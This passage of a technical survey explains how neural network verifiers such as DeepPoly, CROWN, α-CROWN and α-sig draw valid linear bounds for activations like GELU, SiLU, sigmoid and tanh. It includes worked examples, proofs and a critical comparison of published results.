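A symmetry makes many of the later calculations shorter. Since g(−x) = 1 − g(x) for both factors,

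f(−x) = f(x) − x.

The left half of each curve is thus the right half with x subtracted. This identity also makes SiLU's minimum easy to find. SiLU's derivative is σ(x)·(1 + x·σ(−x)), which is zero at x = −t when t·σ(t) = SiLU(t) = 1. This gives t ≈ 1.278, and the minimum value is SiLU(t) − t = 1 − t ≈ −0.278.

The sigmoid approximation of GELU, x·σ(1.702x), equals SiLU(1.702x)/1.702, so a routine that bounds SiLU can also bound this approximation. Its minimum is −0.164, near x = −0.751, and its inflection points are at about x = ±1.410.

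### Interval limits when the function is not monotone

For an increasing activation, the exact output range on [l, u] is [f(l), f(u)]. This shortcut fails for GELU. On [−2, −0.5], it gives a lower limit of −0.046 and an upper limit of −0.154, which a program can at least detect as impossible. On [−3, 0], it gives [−0.004, 0], which looks plausible, but the true range is [−0.170, 0].

The correct rule needs one stored number per function, the location of its minimum. GELU and SiLU first fall and then rise, so the largest value on an interval [l, u] is always at an endpoint. The smallest value is at the stored location if [l, u] contains it, and at an endpoint otherwise.

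If an error makes these limits too narrow, verifiers that compute intermediate intervals by plain interval arithmetic carry it into the next layer and draw that layer's lines over too narrow an interval. Those lines may be correct on that interval and still fail on values outside it that the neuron can reach.

The inflection points, rather than the dip, make the lines harder to find. On [−1, 1], GELU has its minimum inside the interval but is convex throughout, so the chord is a valid upper bound and any tangent is a valid lower bound. On [0, 3], GELU is increasing, so its endpoint values give its exact range, but it changes from convex to concave at √2, so a chord or tangent must be checked before it is used as a bound.

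### Why DeepPoly's endpoint slopes fail

Singh and colleagues proved their rule for functions whose slope is always positive and which are convex exactly when x ≤ 0. GELU meets neither condition. On [−3, 0], its slope is −0.0119 at the left end and 0.5 at the right end. DeepPoly's rule takes the smaller of these and draws the lower line through the left endpoint, where GELU(−3) = −0.0040:

−0.0040 − 0.0119(x + 3).

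At x = −0.75 this line is at −0.031, far above GELU's value of −0.170, so it is not a lower bound. The line's smallest value on the interval is −0.040, at x = 0, so a verifier that used it would wrongly certify that GELU never falls below −0.040 on [−3, 0]. The rule also fails for SiLU on [−4, 0], where its lower line is at −0.215 near SiLU's minimum, while SiLU is at −0.278.

The proof of the rule requires the slope to be smallest at an endpoint of the interval. GELU's slope decreases from x = −3 to x = −√2, where it reaches −0.129, and then increases. The line in the example has a slope of −0.0119, which is not steep enough to keep it below the curve.

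The rule can also fail where GELU is increasing. On [0.5, 1], DeepPoly's lower line is the chord, since l > 0. GELU is convex there, so the chord lies above it. At x = 0.75, the chord is at 0.594 and GELU is at 0.580. On [−3, −1], the rule's upper line is also the chord, and it fails because it falls below GELU at x = −2, where the chord is at −0.081 and GELU is at −0.046.

CROWN's table has similar problems. On [−3, 0] it permits the tangent at any point as a lower line, and the tangent at −3 is exactly the faulty line above. On [−3, 3] it searches for the lower line's touching point to the left of zero, where none exists. The line through the right endpoint touches GELU from below at about 0.976.

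DeepPoly's construction becomes valid for GELU if both lines use the smallest slope on the interval as λ′. This slope is the smallest of f′(l), f′(u) and, if −c lies inside the interval, f′(−c). The integration argument for sigmoid then applies unchanged. On [−3, 0], however, the resulting lines are 0.391 apart, and the area between them is 1.17. Lines that follow the curve's shape reduce the area to 0.354, as the next case shows.

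### Intervals on one side of zero

Shi and colleagues give such a construction for GELU in an appendix to their paper on GenBaB, a method that tightens bounds by splitting intervals. They distinguish intervals on one side of zero from intervals that contain zero in their interior. An interval on one side contains at most one inflection point, so they treat GELU there like an S-shaped function.

For l ≥ 0, the curve increases, and it is convex up to c and concave after it, so CROWN's three cases apply with c in place of zero.

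| Interval with l ≥ 0 | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ c (convex) | chord | tangent at any d in [l, u] |
| l ≥ c (concave) | tangent at any d in [l, u] | chord |
| l < c < u | line through the left endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≥ c, or the chord if d ≥ u | line through the right endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≤ c, or the chord if d ≤ l |

The last row differs from sigmoid in one case, l = 0. No line through the left endpoint is then tangent to the curve at any d ≥ c, so the chord is the upper line for every u. A program should therefore run the same chord test as for sigmoid before searching for a tangent point.

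For u ≤ 0 the order of the curvature is reversed. Reading from left to right, the curve is concave first and convex afterwards, and on part of the range it decreases. A routine written for sigmoid can't take such an interval directly, but the identity f(−x) = f(x) − x turns it into one that the routine can handle. Suppose mx + b is an upper line for f on the mirrored interval [−u, −l]. For any z in [l, u], the point −z lies in the mirrored interval, and

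f(z) = f(−z) + z ≤ −mz + b + z = (1 − m)z + b.

The same calculation works for lower lines, so a program computes both lines on [−u, −l], keeps their intercepts and replaces each slope m with 1 − m. The upper line on [−u, −l] becomes the upper line on [l, u].

For GELU on [−3, −1], the mirrored interval is [1, 3], which contains the inflection point √2. The upper line there passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve at about 1.660, with slope 1.1185 and intercept −0.277. For the lower line, the touching point would be 0.976, which is to the left of the interval, so the lower line is the chord, with slope 1.0773 and intercept −0.236. Mirroring gives the lines on [−3, −1]:

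upper: −0.1185x − 0.277,

lower: −0.0773x − 0.236.

The gap at the midpoint is 0.041 and the area is 0.082. So the chord is the lower line on this interval, but DeepPoly's rule makes it the upper one.

On [−3, 0], the chord is the upper line, and the lower line passes through the left endpoint and touches GELU at x = −0.976. At x = −0.75, the lower line is at −0.178, just below the curve. The area between the two lines is the 0.354 mentioned above.

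### The upper line on an interval that contains zero

For l < 0 < u, Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line, even on intervals such as [−3, 3] that contain both inflection points and two concave regions. They give no proof in the appendix that the chord is an upper bound, but a short one follows from writing the activation as x·g(x).

If x lies in [l, 0], then g(x) ≥ g(l) because g is increasing. Multiplying by x, which is negative or zero, reverses the inequality:

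x·g(x) ≤ x·g(l).

The right-hand side is the straight segment from the left endpoint of the graph to the origin. If x lies in [0, u], then g(x) ≤ g(u), and multiplying by x gives

x·g(x) ≤ x·g(u),

which is the segment from the origin to the right endpoint. The graph therefore lies on or below a path of two segments that meet at the origin. The first has slope g(l) and the second has the larger slope g(u), so the path bends upwards and is itself a convex function. A convex function lies on or below its chord. The path has the same endpoints as the graph, so its chord is the chord of f, and the graph lies below it too.

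The argument doesn't depend on inflection points, so the two concave stretches don't invalidate it. They may bring the curve closer to the two segments but never above them. The chord is also the tightest possible upper line, as it is on a convex stretch.

At x = 0 the function is zero and the chord has the height

−l·u·(g(u) − g(l)) / (u − l).

For GELU on [−1, 1] this is the intercept 0.3413 from the earlier example. On [−3, 1] the chord is 0.211x + 0.630.

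Since the proof uses only that g is increasing, it covers other activations as well. Both approximations of GELU qualify, since in each of them the factor that multiplies x is increasing. So do Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + e^x)), and LiSHT, x·tanh(x), two of the activations that Kern and colleagues use in their tests. A lower line that never fails comes from the same property. The tangent to x·g(x) at zero is g(0)·x, and

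x·g(x) − g(0)·x = x·(g(x) − g(0)) ≥ 0,

because the two factors on the right always have the same sign. For GELU and SiLU, g(0) is ½, so the line x/2 lies below the graph everywhere.

Some implementations lack a proof like this. LeanDojo's *GELU Operator Bounds*, from a library for the Lean proof assistant, calculates its two GELU lines by a chord-style rule but calls them candidates. A theorem that uses them has to assume they are sound.

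### The lower line: a range of valid tangents

The line x/2 is always available, but it is often a poor choice. Shi and colleagues allow any tangent whose tangent point lies between two limits, d₁ and d₂. The tangent at d₁ passes through the left endpoint of the graph, and the tangent at d₂ passes through the right one. The limits solve

f′(d₁)·(d₁ − l) + f(l) = f(d₁),

f′(d₂)·(d₂ − u) + f(u) = f(d₂),

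and a binary search finds each of them.

These limits follow from comparing the curve with its tangent at d, T(x) = f(d) + f′(d)(x − d). If d is in a concave stretch, the tangent lies above the curve near d, so only points between −c and c can give a lower bound. For those points, T is below the curve on the whole convex stretch. To the left of −c, f is concave, and so is f − T, because subtracting a straight line doesn't change the curvature. A concave function on an interval is smallest at one of the endpoints, and f − T is zero or positive at −c, so T is valid on the left if T(l) ≤ f(l). The same argument applies to the right of c, so T is valid over the entire interval if T(l) ≤ f(l) and T(u) ≤ f(u).

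As d increases, the tangent's height at l changes at the rate f″(d)(l − d), which is negative or zero when d is between −c and c and to the right of l. Moving the tangent point to the right therefore lowers the tangent at l, and the same calculation shows that it raises the tangent at u. So there is a smallest d that passes the test at l and a largest d that passes the test at u, and every tangent point between them passes both. The tangent at d = 0 is x/2, which lies below the whole graph, so d = 0 always passes both tests and the range is never empty.

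The equation for d₁ always has the solution d₁ = l, because the tangent at l meets the function at l. If l < −c, that tangent is not a lower bound, and it is the line that made DeepPoly's rule fail on [−3, 0]. A program must therefore start its search from the bracket [−c, 0], which contains exactly one solution. The tangent at −c lies above the function at l, while the tangent at 0 does not. If l ≥ −c, the convex region reaches the left end of the interval, so d₁ = l and no search is needed. The rules for d₂ are the mirror image.

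The end of the bracket nearer to zero always passes the test, so a program that returns this end has a valid tangent even if the search stops after a few steps. Twenty halvings locate d₁ for GELU to within about 0.0000014.

| Function and interval | Upper line | Valid tangent points | Slopes of the lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, [−1, 1] | 0.5x + 0.341 | −1 to 1 | −0.083 to 1.083 |
| GELU, [−3, 1] | 0.211x + 0.630 | −0.976 to 1 | −0.077 to 1.083 |
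| GELU, [−3, 3] | 0.5x + 1.496 | −0.976 to 0.976 | −0.077 to 1.077 |
| SiLU, [−1, 1] | 0.5x + 0.231 | −1 to 1 | 0.072 to 0.928 |
| SiLU, [−4, 4] | 0.5x + 1.928 | −1.879 to 1.879 | −0.083 to 1.083 |

The choice of tangent point within the range affects the area between the chord and the lower line. On [−3, 1], this area is 2.31 for the tangent at −0.976, 3.67 at 0 and 6.98 at 1.

A simpler tool could skip the search. The tangent at GELU's minimum is the horizontal line at −0.170, which is below the whole curve. By symmetry, so is the tangent at 0.752, which is the line x − 0.170. Every tangent point between −0.752 and 0.752 is therefore valid on every interval, and the slopes of these tangents cover the range from 0 to 1. Using only these points excludes slightly negative slopes and slopes slightly above 1. The loss is small on [−3, 1], where the horizontal line leaves an area of 2.35, compared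 with 2.31 for the best tangent. For SiLU, the tangent points valid on every interval run from −1.278 to 1.278.

### Treating SiLU as a product

A verifier can also avoid new case analysis by breaking SiLU into operations it already supports, first computing s = σ(x) and then multiplying x by s. It bounds the sigmoid with the usual two lines. The product has two inputs, so its linear bounds are planes in x and s.

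Suppose x lies in [l, u] and s in [a, b]. The differences x − l, u − x, s − a and b − s are all zero or positive, and so are their products. Multiplying out four of these products gives the bounds known as McCormick planes:

- from (x − l)(s − a) ≥ 0: x·s ≥ ax + ls − la
- from (u − x)(b − s) ≥ 0: x·s ≥ bx + us − ub
- from (x − l)(b − s) ≥ 0: x·s ≤ bx + ls − lb
- from (u − x)(s − a) ≥ 0: x·s ≤ ax + us − ua

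Shi and colleagues use these planes for the multiplications in LSTMs and Vision Transformers. Both lower planes leave the same total gap to a given upper plane over the rectangle, and no other lower plane leaves a smaller one. The same holds for the two upper planes. A weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and likewise for upper planes, so Shi and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1 that a verifier can tune.

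For SiLU on [−1, 1], a = 0.2689 and b = 0.7311. The upper planes are 0.7311x − s + 0.7311 and 0.2689x + s − 0.2689. Averaging them cancels s and leaves 0.5x + 0.2311. Averaging the two lower planes likewise gives 0.5x − 0.2311. The direct construction has the same upper line, but its lower line is 0.5x. Its gap is therefore 0.231, exactly half the decomposed gap of 0.462. If the verifier substitutes the sigmoid's lines into each plane before averaging, the error in those lines widens the decomposed gap to about 0.471.

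The upper line loses no tightness in this example, or on any other interval that contains zero, so all the loss is in the lower line. Weighting the third plane in the list by u/(u − l) and the fourth by −l/(u − l) cancels s and leaves exactly the chord.

It arises because the planes have to hold for every combination of x in [−1, 1] and s in [0.2689, 0.7311], although x determines s. One combination is x = −1 with s = 0.7311, whose product is −0.7311. SiLU never comes near this value, since σ(−1) is 0.2689 and SiLU(−1) is −0.2689. The decomposed lower line still passes through this impossible point, because 0.5·(−1) − 0.2311 = −0.7311. Changing the weights can move the slope of the lower line anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.97, but it doesn't help much, because at x = 0 the line stays at −0.231 or slightly below, while the direct line x/2 passes through zero.

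The planes compare less well on intervals away from zero. On [1, 2], SiLU is convex, and its chord and midpoint tangent are 0.020 apart at the midpoint. The best planes, combined with the chord and midpoint tangent of the sigmoid, are 0.087 apart there, more than four times as much. The upper bound also loses precision here, because x no longer changes sign, so the two planes can't be combined to cancel s.

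Decomposition, however, needs no new proof for each activation, because chaining valid bounds gives a valid bound. GELU can be decomposed into x·Φ(x), and its tanh approximation into a cube, a tanh and a product. But each additional operation adds a relaxation and a back-substitution step. Kern and colleagues point out that breaking Mish into many elementary functions makes the network effectively deeper, which slows the verifier.

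### How auto_LiRPA treats the two functions

In the auto_LiRPA library, α-CROWN uses both approaches, with hand-made rules for some activations and decomposition for others. Kern and colleagues state that GELU has its own rule. According to Shi and colleagues, α,β-CROWN originally had no tunable lines for GELU or multiplication, and they derived both for GenBaB. auto_LiRPA now lists GenBaB as a supported algorithm for general nonlinear functions.

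The evidence for SiLU is less direct. Kern and colleagues, who call the function Swish, don't say explicitly how α-CROWN handles it, but their measurements are consistent with decomposition. On MNIST networks with 100 test images each, α-CROWN's untuned lines proved robustness for 34 images with SiLU, while Kern and colleagues' own direct lines proved it for 76. With GELU, the counts were 64 and 72. A loose hand-made rule for SiLU could produce the same pattern, so these results don't prove that α-CROWN decomposes the function.

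A user therefore can't tell from an activation's name which bounds the tool computes, because one network may contain the function as a single operation with its own rule and another may contain it as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication. For an activation without a rule, auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes how a user can add one. The user defines the activation as a single operation in PyTorch, writes a class that computes its bounds and passes the library a table that links the two. For SiLU, that class would need the function's value and slope, the constants 1.278 and 2.399, and the cases above. The multiplication planes would then be used only for products of two different quantities, such as those in the gates of an LSTM, which no single curve describes.

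## Choosing among the valid lines

CROWN and DeepPoly each fix one upper and one lower line per interval, although many other lines are valid. The lines that give the tightest bound on the network's output depend on the rest of the network. Some methods choose each line by a local rule, such as minimizing the area between the line and the activation curve, while others adjust the lines to tighten the output bound directly.

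### One free number per line

Let f be an S-shaped function and let l < 0 < u. CROWN's upper line touches the curve at the point where the function N from the tangent equation is zero. Call this point d*. Tangents further to the right are valid as well. Let T be the tangent at some d between 0 and u. As with the tangents below GELU, T only has to be checked at the end of the interval beyond the inflection point, which here is l:

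T(l) − f(l) = f(d) − f(l) − f′(d)(d − l) = −N(d).

Since N is positive to the left of d* and negative to the right, the tangent at d is valid exactly when d ≥ d*. For tanh on [−1, 1], the valid tangent points run from 0.458 to 1, and the slopes fall from 0.816 to 0.420. CROWN uses the tangent at 0.458 as its upper line, while DeepPoly uses the tangent at 1.

When d* < u, a verifier needs to consider only the upper lines tangent to the graph between d* and u, so the tangent point is the only free parameter. A valid line with slope less than f′(u) is at or above the graph at u, so it is higher than the tangent at u everywhere to the left. A valid line with slope greater than f′(d*) is at or above the graph at l, so it is higher than CROWN's line everywhere to the right of l. If d* ≥ u, the chord is the tightest upper line and there is no free parameter. The choice of lower line is symmetric.

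### Two neurons whose best lines depend on the output

Let x range over [0, 2], and let two hidden neurons compute σ(x) and σ(2 − x). Both have the pre-activation interval [0, 2], where sigmoid is concave, so the chord is the lower line and any tangent is an upper line. The table below gives the upper bounds for three outputs that a last layer could compute from these neurons.

| Output | Best tangent points | Upper bound with these | Upper bound with midpoint tangents |
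|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) + σ(2 − x) | 1 and 1 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| σ(x) + ½σ(2 − x) | 1.78 and 0.22 | 1.133 | 1.195 |
| σ(x) − σ(2 − x) | 2 (the second neuron uses its chord) | 0.381 | 0.428 |

In the first row, the two midpoint tangents have the same slope, so x cancels in back-substitution. In the second row, x cancels only if the first slope is half the second, as it is for the tangents at 1.78 and 0.22, whose slopes are 0.1235 and 0.2470. In the third row, the second neuron has a negative coefficient, so back-substitution uses its lower line. The resulting expression is largest at x = 2, and the best upper line for the first neuron is exact there.

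In all three rows, the best bound is the true maximum. The tangent at 1.78 leaves more area above the chord than the midpoint tangent does (0.138 versus 0.081), yet it gives the better bound in the second row. The first neuron's best upper line is different in each row, even though its function and interval stay the same. Proving a classifier robust involves one inequality per wrong class, so the best line can change within a single proof.

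### The line with the least area

The least-area rule applies to each neuron separately. On a given interval, the area depends only on the heights of the lines at the midpoint c, so the tangent at c is the best choice where the activation curves in only one direction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit Henriksen and Lomuscio, who developed VeriNet, with the proof for the upper line where the activation is concave.

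On an interval that crosses zero, the rule is to use the upper line that is lowest at c. As d increases, the height at c of the tangent at d changes at the rate f″(d)(c − d), so it falls until d reaches c and then rises. The best choice is therefore again the midpoint tangent if c ≥ d*, and CROWN's line if c < d*.

CROWN's line is therefore not always the one with the least area. For tanh on [−1, 4], d* is still 0.458, because it depends only on l, but the midpoint is 1.5. At the midpoint, CROWN's upper line has a height of 1.279, and the tangent to tanh there has a height of 0.905. Over the interval's width of 5, the area under the tangent is therefore smaller by 1.87.

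Minimizing the area is a sensible choice when nothing is known about the later layers, and it gives good starting lines for the tuning methods below. But a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter output bound. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give an arctan example that compares two choices of lower lines with the same upper lines. The lower lines further from the curve give the tighter output bound, [−2.496, −1.572] rather than [−2.614, −1.572].

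### Network-wise tightness

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation* replaces the area criterion with one for the whole network. A linear approximation is network-wise tightest if no other gives a larger lower bound or a smaller upper bound on any output. As the two-neuron example shows, one set of lines may not achieve this for several outputs at once, so Zhang, Wu and colleagues optimise each output's bound separately.

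With one hidden layer, this optimisation is tractable. The input box determines the pre-activation intervals, and the coefficient of each activation is a fixed weight. The output bound is then a convex function of the slopes and intercepts, and the valid slopes and intercepts form a convex set, so every local optimum is global. In the paper's two-sigmoid example, gradient descent on the tangent points gives the output range [0.307, 5.693], compared with [0.177, 5.817] for DeepPoly's lines.

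Deeper networks lose this property. The coefficient of an early activation contains products of later slopes, and the early lines determine the intervals on which the later lines must hold. Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that needs no optimisation. They compared VeriNet and DeepCert layer by layer on two networks with five hidden layers each. On each network, the tool that certified the larger radius tended to have narrower intermediate intervals.

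Their rule, NeWise, aims to keep those intervals narrow. Its lower line passes through the left endpoint of the graph and its upper line through the right one. NeWise uses the chord on any side where it is valid. Otherwise, it uses the tangent at u for the upper line or the tangent at l for the lower line. Like DeepPoly's lines, NeWise's lines give the exact output range of the activation, but each tangent uses the slope at its own endpoint instead of the smaller of the two endpoint slopes. For tanh on [−2, 0.5], NeWise halves the area between the lines, from DeepPoly's 3.12 to 1.56.

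The theorem behind the title states that these lines are network-wise tightest under two conditions:

- in the first layer's weight matrix, the entries in each column are all positive or all negative;
- all weights in later layers are zero or positive.

Under these conditions, raising one input moves every neuron in the network in the same direction. All neurons therefore reach their lower limits at the same corner of the input box. At that corner, every lower line meets its curve, so no valid lower line could be higher there, and back-substitution adds no error. The opposite corner gives the upper bound.

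The same argument shows that the theorem covers little. If all neurons reach their limits at the same two corners, running the network there already gives the exact range of each output, and so does plain interval arithmetic. Robustness also depends on the difference between two class scores. Subtracting one set of nonnegative weights from another usually leaves weights of both signs, which the second condition excludes.

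In 2022, Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the average certified radius using up to 100 test images per network, and their results are consistent with this interpretation.

| Sigmoid networks | NeWise compared with VeriNet | NeWise compared with DeepCert |
|---|---|---|
| 22 with nonnegative weights | 3% to 61% larger | 2% to 66% larger |
| 11 convolutional, mixed weights | 1% to 35% larger | 1% to 36% larger |
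| 9 fully connected, mixed weights | 7% to 12% smaller | 5% to 12% smaller |

The gain was below 7% on ten of the eleven convolutional networks with mixed weights. The authors suggest that convolutional networks are closer to monotone because their neurons share weights, but they didn't test this. NeWise took from 0.14 seconds per image on a fully connected network with 160 neurons to 154 seconds on one with 3,010. The other rules took about as long, since they all do constant work per neuron.

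The abstract's figure of up to 251.28% improvement in certified bounds refers to the standard deviation of the radius across images, and comes from a tanh network with nonnegative weights. The results for gradient descent on 20 networks with one hidden layer also concern the standard deviation, which was 22% to 151% larger than VeriNet's. These percentages don't measure how much larger the radius itself is.

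### Tuning tangent points by gradient descent

A verifier can also tune the lines for the particular property it has to prove. This requires an optimisable relaxation, a family of valid lines with a free slope or tangent point, and a derivative of the output bound with respect to that free number. The procedure for an upper bound is as follows:

1. Start from valid lines, such as the least-area ones.
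2. Run back-substitution to obtain the output bound.
3. Compute the derivative of this bound with respect to every tangent point.
4. Move each tangent point a small step in the direction that lowers the bound.
5. Return any point that has left its valid range to the nearest end of the range, and repeat from step 2.

In the third row of the two-neuron table, the bound is σ(d) + σ′(d)(2 − d) − ½, where d is the first neuron's tangent point. Its derivative is σ″(d)(2 − d), which is negative between 0 and 2, so each step moves d to the right. The bound falls from 0.428 at d = 1 to 0.392 at d = 1.5 and 0.381 at d = 2. The lines are valid after every step, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) remarks that CROWN and DeepPoly, which use fixed rules, are fast, but that more running time doesn't improve their bounds.

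Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) introduced an early method of this kind in *Fastened CROWN*. It searches for lines that narrow the input intervals of the following neurons. They proved that finding the tightest lines is a non-convex problem even for one of these neurons at a time, so gradient descent may not find the best lines. The search also has to run for every neuron, which limits the size of network it can handle. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, the method didn't always certify a larger radius than the fixed rules.

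*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced α-CROWN, which tunes the bounding lines on parallel hardware. Its best-known tunable parameter is α, the slope of the lower line for ReLU. When a ReLU's input interval contains both negative and positive values, the line αz is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN chooses α by gradient steps. For sigmoid, it tunes the tangent points instead.

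α-CROWN can tune the lines for the intermediate intervals together with those for the output. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that the result can then be tighter than that of a typical linear-programming verifier. A linear-programming solver finds the best bound for the relaxation it receives, but that relaxation rests on fixed intervals. If tuning narrows an interval in the second layer, the lines there can move closer to the curve, and all later bounds benefit.

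In 2026, Kern and colleagues measured how much this tuning helps on smooth activations. They used two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255. With its initial lines, α-CROWN proved robustness for 27 of 100 images on the sigmoid network and 10 on the tanh network. After 20 gradient steps for each output bound, it proved robustness for 33 and 20. The total time on four processor cores rose almost 200-fold, from 16 to 3,185 seconds for sigmoid and from 19 to 3,579 seconds for tanh. A practical verifier should therefore try the untuned lines first and tune only where they fail.

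### Searching for tangent points by trial

Gradient descent adjusts every tangent point separately. In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead control all of them with two numbers, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. For an upper line, the search first tries the tangent at s. If that line is invalid, it multiplies the tangent point by ψ until the line is valid. For tanh on [−1, 1] with s = 0.2 and ψ = 1.5, the tangents at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45 are invalid because these points are below d* = 0.458, so the search stops at 0.675.

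SMAC, a general-purpose tuning program, chooses s between 0.01 and 2 and ψ between 1.01 and 3. It runs the verification with one pair of values, records the output bound, and fits a statistical model to choose the next pair. König and colleagues allow 150 trials for each image. For lower lines, they print negative ranges for both numbers. If those ranges are taken literally, the negative multiplier ψ would move the tangent point back and forth across zero, so an implementation should keep ψ positive and make only s negative.

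The search was compared with CROWN's own choice of tangent points on the first 100 test images for each network. A proof requires the output bound to be positive.

| Network | Perturbation sizes | Average bound at the largest size, before and after | Proofs over all four sizes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0039 to 0.0313 | −15.61, −5.51 | 81, 84 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500, sigmoid | 0.0039 to 0.0313 | −18.45, −16.43 | 5, 8 |
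| MNIST, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.03 to 0.3 | −5.15, −4.18 | 149, 150 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, tanh | 0.0039 to 0.0313 | −65.85, −55.57 | 17, 18 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 25%, calculated by dividing each gain by the size of the new bound. The gain of 10.1 in the first row therefore counts as 184%, although it is 65% of the baseline. The average over the other fifteen settings is about 14%. The number of proofs rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600 attempts, because most of the improved bounds were still well below zero.

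The sigmoid baseline included α-CROWN's tuning, so the gains there show that gradient descent had not found the best lines. The software couldn't yet tune the lines for tanh, so the last row compares the search only with fixed lines. König and colleagues give no run times, but 150 trials per image is a lot of computation for eight additional proofs.

They also found that the tangent points from their search cluster around one value in each layer, while CROWN's are more spread out, and took this as a hint that an optimal region exists. But the search itself would produce such a cluster. A tangent at any positive point lies above the whole concave half of sigmoid, so a neuron with l ≥ 0 always accepts the first attempt, s. All such neurons then share the same tangent point for their upper lines, whether or not it is the best one for each.

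### From slope to intercept

A verifier can tune the slope m directly, instead of the tangent point, if it has a formula for the matching intercept. Such a formula exists for sigmoid and tanh because their derivatives depend only on the function value.

For sigmoid, write s for the value σ(x). The slope is s(1 − s), and setting this equal to m gives the quadratic equation s² − s + m = 0. Its solutions are

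s = ½ ± √(¼ − m).

The larger value is at a point on the concave side, where the tangent is an upper line, and the smaller value is at a point on the convex side, where the tangent is a lower line. For tanh, the slope at value t is 1 − t², so setting it equal to m gives t = ±√(1 − m). Inverting the activation gives the tangent point x, and the intercept is the function value minus mx.

| | Sigmoid, 0 < m ≤ ¼ | Tanh, 0 < m ≤ 1 |
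|---|---|---|
| Value where the slope is m | s = ½ ± √(¼ − m) | t = ±√(1 − m) |
| Touching point x | ln(s / (1 − s)) | ½·ln((1 + t) / (1 − t)) |
| Intercept | s − mx | t − mx |

For sigmoid with m = 0.1, the upper solution is s = 0.8873, which gives x = 2.063 and the line 0.1x + 0.681. By symmetry, the lower line is 0.1x + 0.319. For tanh with m = 0.42, t is 0.7616 and x is 1, which gives the same upper line as the earlier example, 0.42x + 0.342.

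Kern and colleagues give the same solutions, but their tanh formula has arctan where it should have the inverse hyperbolic tangent. On [−2, 2] with m = 0.42, this error would give an intercept of 0.299 instead of 0.342, so the upper line would cross the curve.

The formula also has a convenient derivative. If b is the intercept, then b = f(x) − mx, and differentiating with respect to m gives

db/dm = f′(x)·dx/dm − x − m·dx/dm = −x,

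because f′(x) = m. A small change in slope therefore pivots the line about its touching point. Automatic differentiation can fail for sigmoid at m = ¼, where the derivative of the square root is infinite, but the correct value there is simply 0.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, built a tuning method called α-sig on this map. They write the sigmoid's slope as 1/(2·cosh(x) + 2), which gives the touching points as

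x = ±cosh⁻¹(1/(2m) − 1).

This is equivalent to the logarithm in the table. At each gradient step, α-sig works backwards through the layers to find the sign of each activation's coefficient, which determines whether to use an upper or a lower line for that activation. It then calculates the intercepts from the slopes, updates the slopes and returns them to their valid ranges.

The map removes the search from the tuning loop, but a search is still needed beforehand. On an interval that crosses zero, the valid upper slopes run from f′(u) to f′(d*), and d* has no closed form. Chevalier and colleagues find d* once for each neuron before tuning starts. They approximate the sigmoid near a trial point with a parabola, solve the resulting quadratic equation for the tangent point, and repeat from that point.

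Intervals where the chord is the tightest line need separate treatment, because the slope-to-intercept formula gives a looser line there. That line is the tangent parallel to the chord, which touches the curve outside the interval. For tanh on [−2, 0.5], the tangent has intercept 0.208 and the chord has intercept 0.177. Chevalier and colleagues use a fixed line on such intervals, but their printed test for identifying them compares values of x where it should compare values of σ(x). The corrected test is the same as CROWN's chord test.

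Experiments in 2024 compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random, untrained networks with four sigmoid layers. Each input ranged over [−1, 1], and both methods took 300 steps to compute a lower bound on the sum of the outputs. The first experiment reduced the spread of the random weights from one network to the next, and the second kept it fixed.

| Neurons per layer | α-sig's bound compared with α-CROWN's, first experiment | Second experiment | Time in the first experiment, α-CROWN and α-sig |
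|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −31.8% to +8.0% | −33.0% to +17.9% | 37.4 s, 0.10 s |
| 10 | −28.1% to +14.6% | −2.7% to +28.1% | 37.8 s, 0.11 s |
| 50 | −9.6% to +0.8% | +0.5% to +1.3% | 38.3 s, 0.17 s |
| 100 | −1.6% to +0.4% | +0.5% to +0.7% | 37.9 s, 0.40 s |
| 500 | +0.03% to +1.1% | +1.0% | 53.4 s, 2.65 s |
| 1,000 | +0.1% to +0.8% | +0.1% to +0.2% | 82.9 s, 9.98 s |

A positive percentage means that α-sig's bound was tighter. α-sig's bound was tighter on all 20 networks with at least 500 neurons per layer, but by about 1% at most. On small networks, α-CROWN's was often much tighter. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to α-CROWN's narrower pre-activation intervals; α-sig used plain interval arithmetic to compute its own. The different intervals probably also explain part of α-sig's speed advantage, as do the separate implementations.

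α-sig's lines are the tightest possible for one sigmoid on a given interval, and the losses on small networks show how much still depends on that interval. The comparison on trained networks by Kern and colleagues points the same way. Their method also tunes slopes, and its exact version uses the closed-form solutions for sigmoid and tanh. On the two MNIST networks described above, it started with 29 and 16 proofs, compared with α-CROWN's 27 and 10. After tuning, it reached 33 and 21, compared with 33 and 20, but took 4,966 and 4,953 seconds. The choice of free number thus made little difference to the final count, while better starting lines gave more proofs before tuning.

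### α-CROWN's successors in the competition

*Beta-CROWN* added a second kind of tunable number, β, which lets back-substitution account for the constraints that arise when a verifier splits a problem into cases. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the combined verifier, α,β-CROWN, first tries α-CROWN alone. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and tunes α and β together by gradient descent, handling thousands of subproblems in parallel.

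According to Kern and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. These wins are evidence that the whole program works well, including its case splitting and use of graphics processors. They are weaker evidence that its lines for sigmoid and tanh are good, since many of the competition's benchmark sets contain only ReLU networks.

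## Generating the lines automatically for any activation

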